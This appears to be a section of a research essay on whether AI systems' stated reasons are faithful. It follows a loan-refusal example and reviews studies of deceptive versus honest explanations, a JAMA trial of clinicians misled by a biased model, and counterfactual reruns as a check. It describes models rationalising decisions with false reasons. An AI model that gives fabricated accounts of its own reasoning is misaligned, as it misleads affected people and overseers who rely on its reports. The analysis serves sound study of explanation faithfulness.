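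Even if the decision and the report depend on the same internal state, that state might represent only "refuse", and the model might then make up a reason. Altering the state would change both the decision and the report, but "your debts are too high" would still be a rationalisation. To rule this out, researchers would also have to change the postcode and the debts separately and see whether the stated reason followed whichever one affected the decision. The correlation of 0.89 that Guo and colleagues found doesn't rule it out, because it concerned only whether the model said that removing a given hint would change its answer.

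Fleisher and Zerilli could accept the report under weaker conditions, as long as it identified the relevant cause or predicted the model's decisions well. They would value the shared state mainly because the report might stay accurate when the model changed, whereas a surrogate fitted to the old model would become inaccurate.

The report would reveal the kind of cause that a good justification can hide. Babic and colleagues would point out that it doesn't justify the decision, and a refusal because of a postcode may well be indefensible.

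Those who compare machines with people could say that the model would have passed a test nobody can give a loan officer. Peters could still object that the model's reasons don't bind it, because training has fitted its reports to its behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could also do the reverse and adjust a model's behaviour until it matches its explanations. A bank that did this might make "your debts are too high" the true reason for later refusals, but the training wouldn't change why the model had refused earlier applicants.

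## How people respond to the reasons machines give

Even if the bank's model gives the loan applicant a true reason for refusing her loan, she still has to understand it and be able to use it. A false reason might satisfy her just as well, and then the bank couldn't tell from her satisfaction whether it had explained its decision. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people react to true and false reasons.

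### Blame and trust

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips report three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that face conflicting norms and have to break one. They compared explanations of what the robot did with justifications, which also name the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. This supports Kolářová and Schmude's claim that people accept an unwelcome decision more easily if they know the aims behind it.

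Malle and Phillips conclude that people blame the robot for breaking the norm but credit it with general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The robot deserves that credit only if the norm it names affected its choice. The experiments measured how people reacted to the robot's words, not whether those words accurately described any decision process. A programmer could attach the same justification to a robot that chose at random, and listeners who didn't know this would have no reason to react differently.

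Other studies found smaller or more conditional effects. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot did something morally ambiguous and explained it as good, logical or normal, or as serving itself or others. The explanation it gave made little difference to how moral or trustworthy people thought it was. In a study by Vonasch, a human or a robot made a strangely generous offer of a cookie with two dollars, and justified it by mentioning having eaten cookies with friends. Participants found this reason implausible from a robot but not from a human, so they trusted the robot less and accepted its offer less often.

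People seem to mind when a robot misleads them about itself. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that participants offered fewer justifications for a robot that hid facts about itself than for the other kinds of deception. They were also most likely in that case to say that someone besides the robot was involved. Applicants might react similarly to a bank whose chat system concealed the role of the postcode, but only if they found out.

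### Four outcomes that studies merge

A reason can affect at least four things, and studies of explanations often treat them as one. For the bank, they are:

- **Trust:** the applicant thinks the system is competent and fair.
- **Agreement:** she accepts its verdict, or a loan officer follows its recommendation.
- **Detecting errors:** she or the officer accepts correct verdicts and rejects wrong ones.
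- **Contesting:** she can identify a ground for challenging the refusal and put it to somebody who has the power to reverse it.

People's sense that they understand a machine and their trust in it can change independently. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), a robot explained that it had broken one rule because keeping it would have meant breaking more important ones. People found its full explanations clearer than two comparison versions, and agreed more strongly that they understood how it made decisions. The version they heard accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each rating. But their trust in the robot's ability to follow norms was not significantly higher than with one of the comparison versions.

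*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the system's advice was correct, so it could not distinguish people who would catch errors from people who simply agreed. Anyone who followed the advice blindly would have scored perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice would have different implications.

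### Explanations for false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. In the main part of the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and the participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. For 300 of the participants, the label came with an explanation.

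GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations. To get a deceptive explanation for a false headline, the researchers had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because...". The resulting explanation was an argument for a verdict the researchers had chosen, not a description of how any system had reached it.

The researchers estimated that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Both groups saw the wrong label, so the extra change came from the explanation.

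Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that someone who already believes a true headline can raise her rating only a little when the system agrees with her, but can lower it a lot when the system contradicts her. The researchers did not register the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with labels alone.

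Another part of the experiment used trivia, and one of its printed examples has the facts reversed. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and lists as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange. The results above come from headlines, but the mistake raises some doubt about how well the researchers checked their material.

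Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was illogical, meaning that even if true, it would not have shown that the headline was true. The loan applicant wouldn't have this protection, because "We refuse people whose debts exceed our limit, and yours do" is logical, even though her postcode caused the refusal.

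### Right and wrong answers from a language model

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with correct answers separately from agreement with wrong ones. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details that support the answer, whether or not those details reflect how the model produced it.

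| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likely to ask a follow-up question when it was right | Likely to ask one when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. (People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.)

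A system's users can become more accurate without getting better at spotting its mistakes. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 63 to 72 per cent. But people would have corrected fewer of Theta's mistakes, because the share of its wrong answers they rejected fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent when they were given explanations.

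The figures for follow-up questions come closest to measuring whether people would contest a decision, although participants only reported what they would do and could not ask Theta anything. Participants were more likely to want to ask about a wrong answer than about a right one when the answer came with sources, but not when it came with an explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent.

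In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) similarly reports that non-experts judging factual claims with an AI system's help used the evidence behind its verdicts less when they had a written explanation. They turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

Mercier and Sperber expect people to judge other people's reasons strictly, and these results only partly fit that expectation. Listeners penalised explanations that contradicted themselves or did not support the conclusion, but they were easily misled by consistent explanations that contained false claims.

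### Doctors and a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in the medical journal *JAMA* in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing patients' breathing to fail. Some of the AI advice they saw came from a standard model and some from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the patients' X-rays.

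Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Advice from the standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. Advice from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Explaining the biased advice therefore improved accuracy by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so explanations may have helped a little, but even the most favourable figure would not have offset the 11.3-point loss. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

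The trial used an older kind of system, and its result may not apply to written reasons from a language model. Results for highlighted images are also mixed. Highlighting helped the radiologists in the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with highlighting as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding highlighting raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they trusted and understood the highlighting, but this does not show whether it would help them catch a mistake.

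### Why acceptance is no evidence of a true reason

Suppose the bank sends out 100 letters with true reasons and 100 with false but plausible ones, and 80 applicants in each group accept the reason they receive. Half of the accepted reasons are false, the same share as in all the letters. Acceptance is evidence that a reason is true only if people accept true reasons more often than false ones. Danry and colleagues' results give no grounds for assuming that they do, since false explanations made people believe false headlines more. Trust is also poor evidence that a reason is true, because it depends on what the listener already thinks and how plausible the reason sounds.

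Training language models on people's preferences can make this worse, because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, as Kim and colleagues note.

Users may like the reasons a machine gives, but that does not show that the reasons are faithful. Those who think people are owed a justification instead face a similar problem, because a bad argument can also persuade people. A reason can even help people detect errors without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's system of false but useful highlights showed.

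### What would protect a listener

The applicant would be much better placed to see where the stated reason fails if the bank sent her, along with "Your debts are too high", the results of rerunning the model a few times with her details changed. If the model refused her ten times out of ten with her debts halved, but approved her nine times out of ten with a different postcode, she could see that the letter was wrong without knowing anything about statistics or neural networks. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, which is some reason to hope that people would notice a contradiction like this one. Links to sources could confirm that her debts were high, but not that her debts were why the model refused her.

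The bank has an incentive to show only reruns that make it look good, so a regulator or an independent tester should choose which details to change.

The robot study by Vasileiou and colleagues suggests that follow-up questions may help too. But just allowing questions may achieve little, because explanations make people less inclined to ask any. The letter could include the obvious question she might ask, "Would lower debts have changed this decision?", and offer to run the test. The answer should come from running the model again, because a chat system that has given a false reason may keep justifying it for as long as she keeps asking.

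Before the bank uses any stated reasons, it should also test whether they help people predict the model's next decision. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as the predictors. The bank could show one group of people some decisions with the stated reasons and another group the decisions alone, then ask both what the model will decide about similar applicants. A third group should see the decisions with reasons given for other applicants. If the third group predicts as well as the first, the content of the reasons isn't helping, and people may only be reacting to the presence of an explanation.

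*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a control of this kind. Clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with a dose recommended by AI, and then with an explanation as well. The researchers had scrambled the explanations without telling the clinicians, pairing patients' features with the wrong contributions to the dose. Experts removed any pairing that might make sense in a rare case.

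The bank's test should include people with low debts from the poorer district and people with high debts from the richer one, so that it can reveal when debts are falsely given as the reason for a refusal. If an applicant learns from this test that the model would refuse her whatever she owed, she can challenge the use of her postcode, as long as someone at the bank has the authority to reopen her case.
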